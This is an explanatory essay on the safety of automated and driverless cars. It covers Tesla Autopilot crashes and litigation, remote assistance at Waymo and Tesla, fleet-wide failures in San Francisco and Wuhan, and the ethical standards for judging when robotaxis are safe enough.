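NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes before closing an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. In more than half of the 109 crashes it could assess in enough detail, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to respond. The sample contains only crashes, so it doesn't measure how often drivers stepped in successfully. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers, but more crashes followed, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate.

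In October 2025 the agency opened another inquiry, into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reports of the cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. Even an attentive supervisor has very little warning or time to react when a car waits properly at a red light and then suddenly pulls away.

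Tesla claims that drivers using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counters with NHTSA data showing 950 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in which airbags deployed between January and September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. The increase could reflect more driving, and Motorhead's claim that crashes grew faster than miles relies on Tesla's own mileage figures. Tesla's ratio doesn't isolate the software's effect either, because owners choose when to switch it on and take over when it drives badly.

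On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys and supervising its Autopilot when he looked away and bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Electrek.

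Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's reputation misled McGee and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

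Both explanations may be right. McGee shouldn't have reached for his phone, and a system that drives well for hours gives people the confidence to do that.

### A helper hundreds of miles away

Driverless cars have no supervisor on board, but they can still request help from a remote employee. In remote assistance, the employee gives advice while the software drives. A connection delay matters far more in remote driving, where the employee steers using images that show where the car was a moment earlier.

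In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use staff who answer requests from automated vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can't drive them, and that if nobody answered a truck's request, it would make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo replied in a letter on 17 February that it has never used remote driving. Its agents answer requests from a shared queue, usually within seconds, and don't watch particular cars. The car often resolves its question before they reply. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles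 an hour with the steering fixed. Waymo had never used it outside training. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, checked in 2025 that the agents' work met the industry's definition of assistance.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff step in. A later count of Waymo's remote help in California, covering July to September 2026, averages 73 cases an hour. Even if Waymo had hired nobody since February, each agent on duty would have handled about one Californian case an hour, which gives little reason to think that people are secretly driving the cars.

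Markey's office also objects to the delay on connections to the Philippines, a median of 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for Waymo's American centres. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a stationary car waits several seconds for an answer. The office has better reason to doubt that cars will always reject bad advice.

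### The wrong answer in Austin

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 raises doubt about whether a human supervisor makes an automated car safer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car correctly stopped, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

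Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved off and one behind it. The incident happened about two months after Waymo finished its school-bus fix, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The agent may have had a poor picture or misread it. The longer delay to the Philippines can't have been the reason, because the agent was in Michigan.

Waymo says its cars can reject suggestions that their software rates as unsafe. This helps when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check it with its own sensors and wait for a cyclist to pass. But the car requested help with the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the stop arms fold, which would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute.

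### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla allows remote driving, which it called a last resort in its reply to Markey of 26 March 2026. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Through September, Tesla had reported five collisions that happened while a remote operator was controlling one of its taxis. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists them, based on Electrek's reporting.

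| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. It went onto a grassy slope while the operator was controlling it, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Adding a second human didn't prevent the two earlier crashes, which happened with a safety monitor on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

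Delay might have contributed to the faster crashes. Tesla hasn't disclosed how long its delay is, but if video took 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and a command to return, a car at 9 miles an hour would move 1.2 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. In the Dallas crash, the car would have moved only 5 centimetres. A poor view of the car's sides seems a likelier explanation for that crash, since the car was squeezing between the SUV and a concrete mixer.

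Motorhead points out that in four of the five cases the taxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over, and that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes remote driving. The contrast mostly reflects the companies' designs, because Waymo and Zoox staff can't drive the cars remotely and so can't crash them. It doesn't show that Tesla's operators are bad at the job, since they take over cars in awkward places and Tesla hasn't published how many they have moved without damage. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the companies' remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

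### When a person does add safety

Trained test drivers have prevented collisions. Google told California's regulator that its test cars drove 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. Its drivers took control 69 times because they judged the situation unsafe. Google replayed those moments in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, two of which involved traffic cones. The drivers prevented about one contact every 33,000 miles. In 272 other cases the software detected a fault and told the driver to take over, which drivers did in 0.84 seconds on average.

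Those drivers reacted far faster than most people do in takeover experiments. Watching the road was their job, and the software failed every thousand miles or so, often enough to keep them expecting trouble. The Uber employee in Tempe was also employed to watch the road, but her employer didn't make sure she did. Even a good test driver needs time to act, so a supervisor can help more when a car hesitates at a junction than when it suddenly swerves.

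A remote helper can take as long as they need if the car has first stopped somewhere safe. People are good at judging whether a road is closed for the day or a delivery van is about to move, and they can deal with other people. After the Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But helpers can only judge what they can see, and a camera view that shows the front of a bus may not show its stop arm.

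They also need a manageable workload. One request an hour is easy to handle, but requests don't arrive evenly. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and 70 agents took 10 seconds over each request, the last car would wait well over two minutes. Too little work is also risky. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, and although they answer specific requests instead of constantly watching the road, they still have to be alert when one arrives.

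A supervisor has to be able to act on what she sees. Electrek reported that when Tesla launched its taxis in Austin, it moved the safety monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. A monitor there may be able to stop the car but can't steer it away from another car.

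## What changes when every car shares the same software?

Seventy remote agents can look after 3,000 cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. That would be a fairly safe assumption for human drivers, because one person's lapse of attention in Phoenix doesn't make a lapse in Austin more likely. But a driverless fleet is vulnerable to shared failure, a fault that affects many cars at once because they run the same software or rely on the same service.

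### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. On average, one car fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures in a day is very nearly e^(−1)/*k*!. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million, so such a day would come about once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose every failure has the same cause. All 1,000 cars then fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and none fail on the other days. The average is still one failure per day.

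| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | Practically none | 69% |
| Ten or more failures in a day | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

A fleet whose cars share a software fault will probably look flawless in its first year. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the mileage suggests, because calculations such as the rule of three assume independent events.

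Real fleets fall somewhere in between. But even if only a tenth of each car's risk came from the shared cause, the whole fleet would fail about once in 27 years. Human drivers aren't fully independent either, because black ice can catch dozens of them on the same bend, though some will have slowed down early or stayed at home.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many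 requested confirmation at once that a backlog left cars stopped in the road.

A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. If the agents can answer 600 requests an hour and receive 500, hardly any car waits. If they receive 750 an hour, 150 requests are unanswered after the first hour, and a new one waits 15 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 30 minutes.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stalled taxis were blocking other Waymo taxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

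SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Counting stoppages is more plausible because one car could stall several times, and estimates from the following September put only about 1,200 Waymo cars in the city.

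While the cars waited, a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more.

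Passengers seem to have fared better than the city. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that it completed most of the trips under way. In the same article, Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is fair in that each car did roughly what its designers intended. But the designers had also chosen when a car should request help, and that rule, prudent when the fleet was small, became hazardous as it grew.

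Waymo blames the outage for most of the gridlock, which is believable because so many signals were dark. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised for its part but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go cars in Wuhan appear to have lost a service they all depended on. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more, while a later FintecDaily commentary estimates 80 to 100.

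The commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who also suspected a lost connection because so many cars had stopped together. But *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July.

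One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and he told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that large trucks sped past on both sides. When he called for help on the screen in the back of the car, the call kept disconnecting. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue".

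Elsewhere, traffic police had to help passengers out. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

Lu said his car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system finally responded. If so, the car could still drive and had been waiting for an instruction. As in San Francisco, the help line failed when people needed it because the fault that stopped the cars also caused a surge of calls.

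### The same closure, the same mistake

Cars can share a failure without all stopping at once, as when three Waymo cars drove into the same closure on Route 101. If a driverless car enters a construction zone by mistake, the next car with the same software may well follow, whereas one person's mistake is little evidence of what the driver behind will do. In its June recall filing to NHTSA, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars had the defect.

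Waymo says nobody was hurt, but the response affected everyone who used the service on freeways. On the day California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Nobody would close the freeways to all human drivers because three of them had ignored some cones, but taking every car off the freeway makes sense when the cars share a fault.

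### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stop works best when the car can reach a shoulder. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. Suppose a driver is following a van at 65 miles an hour, and the van changes lanes to reveal a stopped taxi 70 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, their car hits the taxi at about 49 miles an hour. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025, one of its engineering directors acknowledged that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe.

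A car that stops in the middle of an intersection can block two streets at once. One that stops on a railway crossing may be in the path of a freight train that needs a mile to stop.

A stopped car can also harm people who are nowhere near it by delaying an ambulance or fire engine. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year. Some involved cars that had stopped on the way to an emergency or in front of a fire station (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Firefighters can phone Waymo to ask it to move a car, but a deputy chief in San Francisco told city supervisors that firefighters can't always get through and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

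If a car's cameras or main computer have failed, stopping where it is may be safer than crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder. A lost phone connection is different, because the sensors and brakes still work. A draft of China's new safety standard required cars to handle such a loss on their own, according to FintecDaily. The final standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, sets requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre (Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*).

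According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. This is persuasive because a Level 4 car is supposed to manage without a person to fall back on.

### One lesson for every car

Shared software also lets a fleet learn in a way that people can't. Suppose each driver makes a certain mistake about once every three years, and learns from it the first time. A thousand drivers will make it a thousand times before they have all learned, and new drivers will have to learn the same way. A fleet of 1,000 cars with the same initial error rate will make it about once a day. If engineers fix the fault within 60 days, the fleet will make it about 55 times before it stops.

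A company can change how all its cars drive with one software update, which no driving school can do for human drivers. Within three days of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was sending its cars an update with information about regional outages, so that they could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights were out.

Sending a fix to every car is quick, but engineers first have to notice the fault and work out its cause. A fix that doesn't work will also fail in every car. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, but they entered more of them that autumn. A fix can also cover too few situations. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco again, this time around the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026.

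An update can also make every car worse at once, whereas human drivers don't all get worse on the same day. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall over cars passing school buses covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 until just before the release of 5 November.

### Staged release, rollback and fleet limits

Software companies reduce this danger by sending an update to a small share of users first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Waymo's school-bus software fix reached its fleet over 12 days. That could have been a staged release, or it might only reflect when the cars were free to update.

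A staged release catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. In autumn 2025 about 3,000 Waymo cars received 12 citations for passing school buses in 50 days, or one for every 12,500 days of driving by a single car. If Waymo had tried the August release on 150 cars for a week, the chance of even one citation would have been about 8%. A two-month trial would have raised it to about 50%. Waymo's own monitoring would have been more likely to reveal the fault, since not every illegal pass leads to a citation. But when an update contains a repair, a longer trial leaves most of the fleet with the old fault for longer.

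Rollback means returning the cars to the previous software version when a new one causes problems. It can be much faster than writing a fix, but it brings back whatever faults the old version had. Some Waymo cars were apparently passing school buses before the August release, so a rollback might have reduced the problem without ending it. A rollback wouldn't have helped in San Francisco, where the trigger was outside the software, or in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection.

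Fleet limits restrict how many cars can drive, or where and when. A cap of 300 cars means that at most 300 can fail together, though it doesn't make any of them safer. In San Francisco's *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144*, city agencies objected that California had let Waymo start commercial service without any limit on area, hours or fleet size. China effectively imposed a limit when it stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan stoppage. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, companies could then neither add cars nor expand to new cities. Permits had begun to resume in some cities by late July.

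A cap on fleet size allows some avoidable crashes if the cars it keeps off the road are safer than the drivers who replace them. On Waymo's figures, people have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. It would make more sense to tie the size of a fleet to how many stalled cars the company can respond to and tow away within, say, half an hour. Waymo could then add cars by hiring more agents and recovery crews.

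Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can close a zone to driverless cars during an incident, and any car already inside must leave (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The deadline for directing the fleet out is two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. But the order has to reach the cars electronically, and the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

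## How safe is safe enough?

Limits on a driverless fleet depend on a judgement about how safe its cars must be before a city should want more of them. The usual answer is "safer than a human driver", but that doesn't specify which driver or what kind of car, or address whether the city could save more lives by improving its buses.

### Choosing the comparison

The most common standard for automated cars is that they should do less harm than human drivers. It comes from a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving, which said in 2017 that regulators should license the cars only if they were expected to meet this standard, which it called a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, say that the German car industry in particular has adopted it as its guide.

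Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a year on certain streets. If they were all sober and attentive, they would have 60, and if they also had new cars with automatic emergency braking, they would have 45. A driverless fleet that had 50 crashes would be safer than current drivers and safer than sober, attentive ones, but not safer than sober, attentive drivers in new cars. How much that last comparison matters depends on whether the city can get such drivers into new cars.

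A fleet can also look safe because of its equipment rather than its driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. In their hypothetical example, automated cars have a death rate 10% below that of ordinary traffic only because they have automatic braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with a person driving, but the comparison with ordinary traffic doesn't show this. Something similar may happen with driver assistance. Koopman and Widen cite Noah Goodall's estimate that early users of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars did better than the US average. The effect seems small for Waymo, since its insurance claims were also far below those of people driving recent cars.

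Waymo's always-attentive NIEON model is a stricter standard than the average driver, and Koopman's careful driver, who slows down before any hazard appears, is stricter still. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) calls Koopman's version the professional standard, because we already expect it of bus drivers. The newsletter is somewhat sympathetic to this standard but objects that two good bus drivers may pass the same parked cars at different speeds without either being wrong. We decide what a driver should have foreseen only after a crash, but engineers need to know beforehand. If regulators define the standard only after each crash, no car can meet it, because a slower car would always have done better.

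Changing Lanes suggests fixed rules for places where the warning signs are obvious, such as school zones at drop-off time. The street in Santa Monica where a Waymo car hit a child would have been an easy case for such a rule. Where the signs are less obvious, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived, and regulators would agree in advance that a bad outcome doesn't prove fault. This approach seems workable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions an even stricter goal, a fleet that is never at fault in a crash.

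Figures for real professional drivers are scarce and disputed. In July 2026, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claimed that the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars are 14 times safer than its average driver. According to Gothamist, the study behind the claim also found that Waymo's cars cause crashes with serious injuries or deaths 1.5 times as often as taxis and ride-hailing cars do. But City Journal objects that the study's two sources don't match. The figures for all vehicles came from police records and used a broad definition of serious injury that includes concussions, while those for taxis came from reports to the city's taxi commission. Since yellow taxis cause more injury crashes than drivers in general, the factor of 14 is probably much too high.

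Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, thinks the comparison should cover more than cars. If driverless cars are 20% safer per mile but lead people to drive 30% more, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This is a serious objection to cars that are only slightly safer than people. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes increased.

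Driverless taxis could increase the risk for people who give up the bus. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites an estimate that drivers die at 10 times the rate of transit riders. Even if a driverless taxi cut a driver's risk by 80%, which nobody has shown for deaths, someone who switched to it from the bus would double their risk. On these figures, one person who gave up driving would offset about eight who gave up the bus. Streetsblog NYC (2026) expects driverless taxis in New York to draw people away from public transport, so their effect on safety there would depend on how many passengers used to drive and how many used to take transit.

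Zipper also lists cheaper ways to prevent crashes, including speed limiters, roundabouts, narrower lanes and traffic cameras. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has driverless taxis. He accepts that a city can do several of these things at once, so they aren't a reason to keep a safer car off the road. But he worries that politicians will put off redesigning dangerous streets because they expect driverless cars to solve the problem.

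### The case for early release

Waiting for a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, co-author of the RAND report on test mileage, and her colleague David Groves tried to estimate how many. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The researchers used a model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), that calculates how many people would die each year with and without driverless cars. It doesn't predict the future; the user supplies assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over the first 15 years, and it never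 did worse over the long term. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than people | By 2035 | From the start |
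| 80% of all miles are driverless | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% safety improvement accounts for very little of this result. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving prevent 200 deaths. Cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving prevent 28,800. Early release saves more lives because it makes the second situation arrive sooner. The argument therefore holds only if people take up driverless cars sooner when sales start sooner, and if the cars improve mainly through widespread use.

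The second assumption now looks weaker than it did in 2017. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting might do no harm if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but calls this implausible. Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, which followed about a decade of testing with staff on board. For injuries, that already exceeds the 75% threshold. Even now, the fleet's total distance is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. The record covers only city streets and provides little evidence about deaths, but it suggests that a careful company can achieve much of the improvement with a small fleet. Waymo still had to put some cars on public roads to achieve this, which a rule requiring near-perfection might have prevented.

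Nobody could enforce the 10% threshold, because a company would need billions of miles to show a drop that small in the death rate. RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay, and she thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. During the research, her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

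### What a good average can hide

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect anything like this to happen, but he uses it to show that people care about more than the number of deaths, since hardly anyone would call this outcome a success.

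A person with 40 blameless years on the road still has to answer for running a red light while drunk, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat software differently. If a driverless car does something that would be negligent in a human driver, its maker can't excuse it by pointing to the lives its other cars have saved.

The other problem is who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They would save 900 lives overall but make the streets more dangerous for people who may never ride in one. Waymo's record shows no such shift so far, since injury crashes fell at least as much for pedestrians and cyclists as overall. A small group could still be worse off without affecting those figures much. Koopman believes Waymo's cars have been perhaps 10 times worse than human drivers around school buses, although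 a rough comparison with the national survey of bus drivers suggested the opposite.

Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. A fleet must do no more harm overall than human drivers, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved safety defects. In the long run, he would also judge the whole transport system by deaths per person rather than per mile.

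A fleet may fail one requirement and still prevent many injuries. Changing Lanes points out that a drunk or exhausted person might drive any kilometre that a safer-than-average car doesn't. A regulator can often avoid choosing between enforcing the requirement and preventing those injuries by restricting the fleet instead of banning it. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, they kept operating on the streets where their record is good.

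### Forty deaths instead of a hundred

Suppose that in a city of a million people, human drivers would kill 100 people a year and driverless cars would kill 40. Of those 40, suppose 30 would have died either way and 10 would have lived if people had been driving. Driverless cars would then save 70 people a year and kill those 10, though in reality nobody could identify the people in either group.

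Someone who adds up lives subtracts 10 from 70 and approves. It makes no difference who the 10 are.

Other people ask whether we can justify the change to each person it affects, an approach philosophers call contractualism and associate with T. M. Scanlon. If everyone in the city faces the same risk, this approach leads to the same answer. Each person's chance of dying on the road falls from 100 in a million to 40 in a million, so everyone, including the 10, had a good reason to agree beforehand. Afterwards, someone could object on behalf of any of the 10 that she would have lived if the city had refused the cars, but if it had refused them, someone could have made the same kind of objection on behalf of any of the 70.

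The two approaches give different results if all 10 belong to one group. Suppose 900,000 people travel by car and the other 100,000 only walk or cycle.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with driverless cars | Each person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who travel by car | 95 | 25 | 74% lower |
| People who only walk or cycle | 5 | 15 | Three times as high |

The total is still 40, so someone who adds up lives still approves. But the people on foot have no reason to agree, because their risk has tripled to make other people's journeys safer. To justify the change to them, the city would have to bring their risk back down, perhaps by making the cars drive more slowly near crossings.

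The approaches can also disagree about a known fault. Suppose all 10 deaths come from one software fault that engineers could fix in a month. The fleet prevents a net 60 deaths a year, or five a month, so waiting for the fix would mean five more deaths. If the company releases the cars at once, the fault will kill, on average, fewer than one person before it is fixed. Adding up lives favours immediate release, but the family of anyone the fault killed in that month could say that the company knew about it and went ahead. Either choice would be hard to justify to the families of those who died because of it.

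### Consent and responsibility

Schneier discusses a comparison with drug trials, quoting a book author who says that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. That is true of those 10 people, who would otherwise have lived. But if more people would die without the drug, it doesn't follow that the trial should stop.

Unlike patients in a clinical trial, Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test, though pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. Since nobody can ask every pedestrian, a decision by officials who answer to voters is probably the nearest substitute for consent.

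The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that driverless cars would trade some people's lives for others'. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin replied in "Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles" (2015) that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so the cars lower everyone's risk and sacrifice no one in particular. Their argument works for the first version of the example, where everyone faces the same risk, but not for the version where pedestrians' risk triples.

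Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin then asked who should be responsible for the remaining crashes. They worried that making manufacturers fully liable might discourage them from developing cars that save lives. They thought it fair to blame a passenger for failing to intervene only if she had a real chance to do so. They preferred that all users share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user takes the same risk with other people's safety and only luck determines whose car crashes.

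Their proposal suits privately owned cars better than the driverless taxis now in service. A Waymo passenger has about as much control over the software as a bus passenger has over the driver. The company chooses the software and owns the fleet, so it makes more sense for the company to pay for crashes, which also gives it a reason to prevent them.

### Could human driving become wrong?

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in "When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots" (2017) that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars pose less risk to others than human drivers do, people should no longer be allowed to drive. Their reasoning was that we wouldn't accept a robot that drove as badly as a drunk person, and that every human driver would be like that robot compared with a good enough machine.

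The argument rests on the risk to other people, so a driver can't answer it by accepting the danger to herself. But it depends on people having a safer alternative they can use. Waymo serves only parts of some cities, has no long record in snow, and doesn't serve a farmer 50 miles from town. A careful driver may also pose much less risk than the average one, and a speed limiter and an alcohol lock would reduce the danger while still letting people drive. If driverless cars become cheap, widely available and clearly less deadly, enjoyment won't be a good enough reason to keep driving on busy streets.

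### Ordinary crossings

In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich recalls being surprised that Stanford's engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk rather than on trolley dilemmas, in which every option kills someone. The crosswalk turned out to be the harder problem. Above walking pace, no car can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants to travel everywhere at walking pace, so somebody has to choose a speed.

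If driverless cars slowed from 25 to 15 miles an hour for 200 metres outside a school, each trip would take 12 seconds longer. Over 100,000 trips, the delay would total about 330 hours, and a few children might escape injury. In Himmelreich's words, "Algorithms become policy," because an engineer makes this choice for the whole fleet, while a human driver makes it for one car on one morning.

Designing a car to copy human drivers is also an ethical choice, because the car might learn their biases. Himmelreich cites research in Portland that found twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer.

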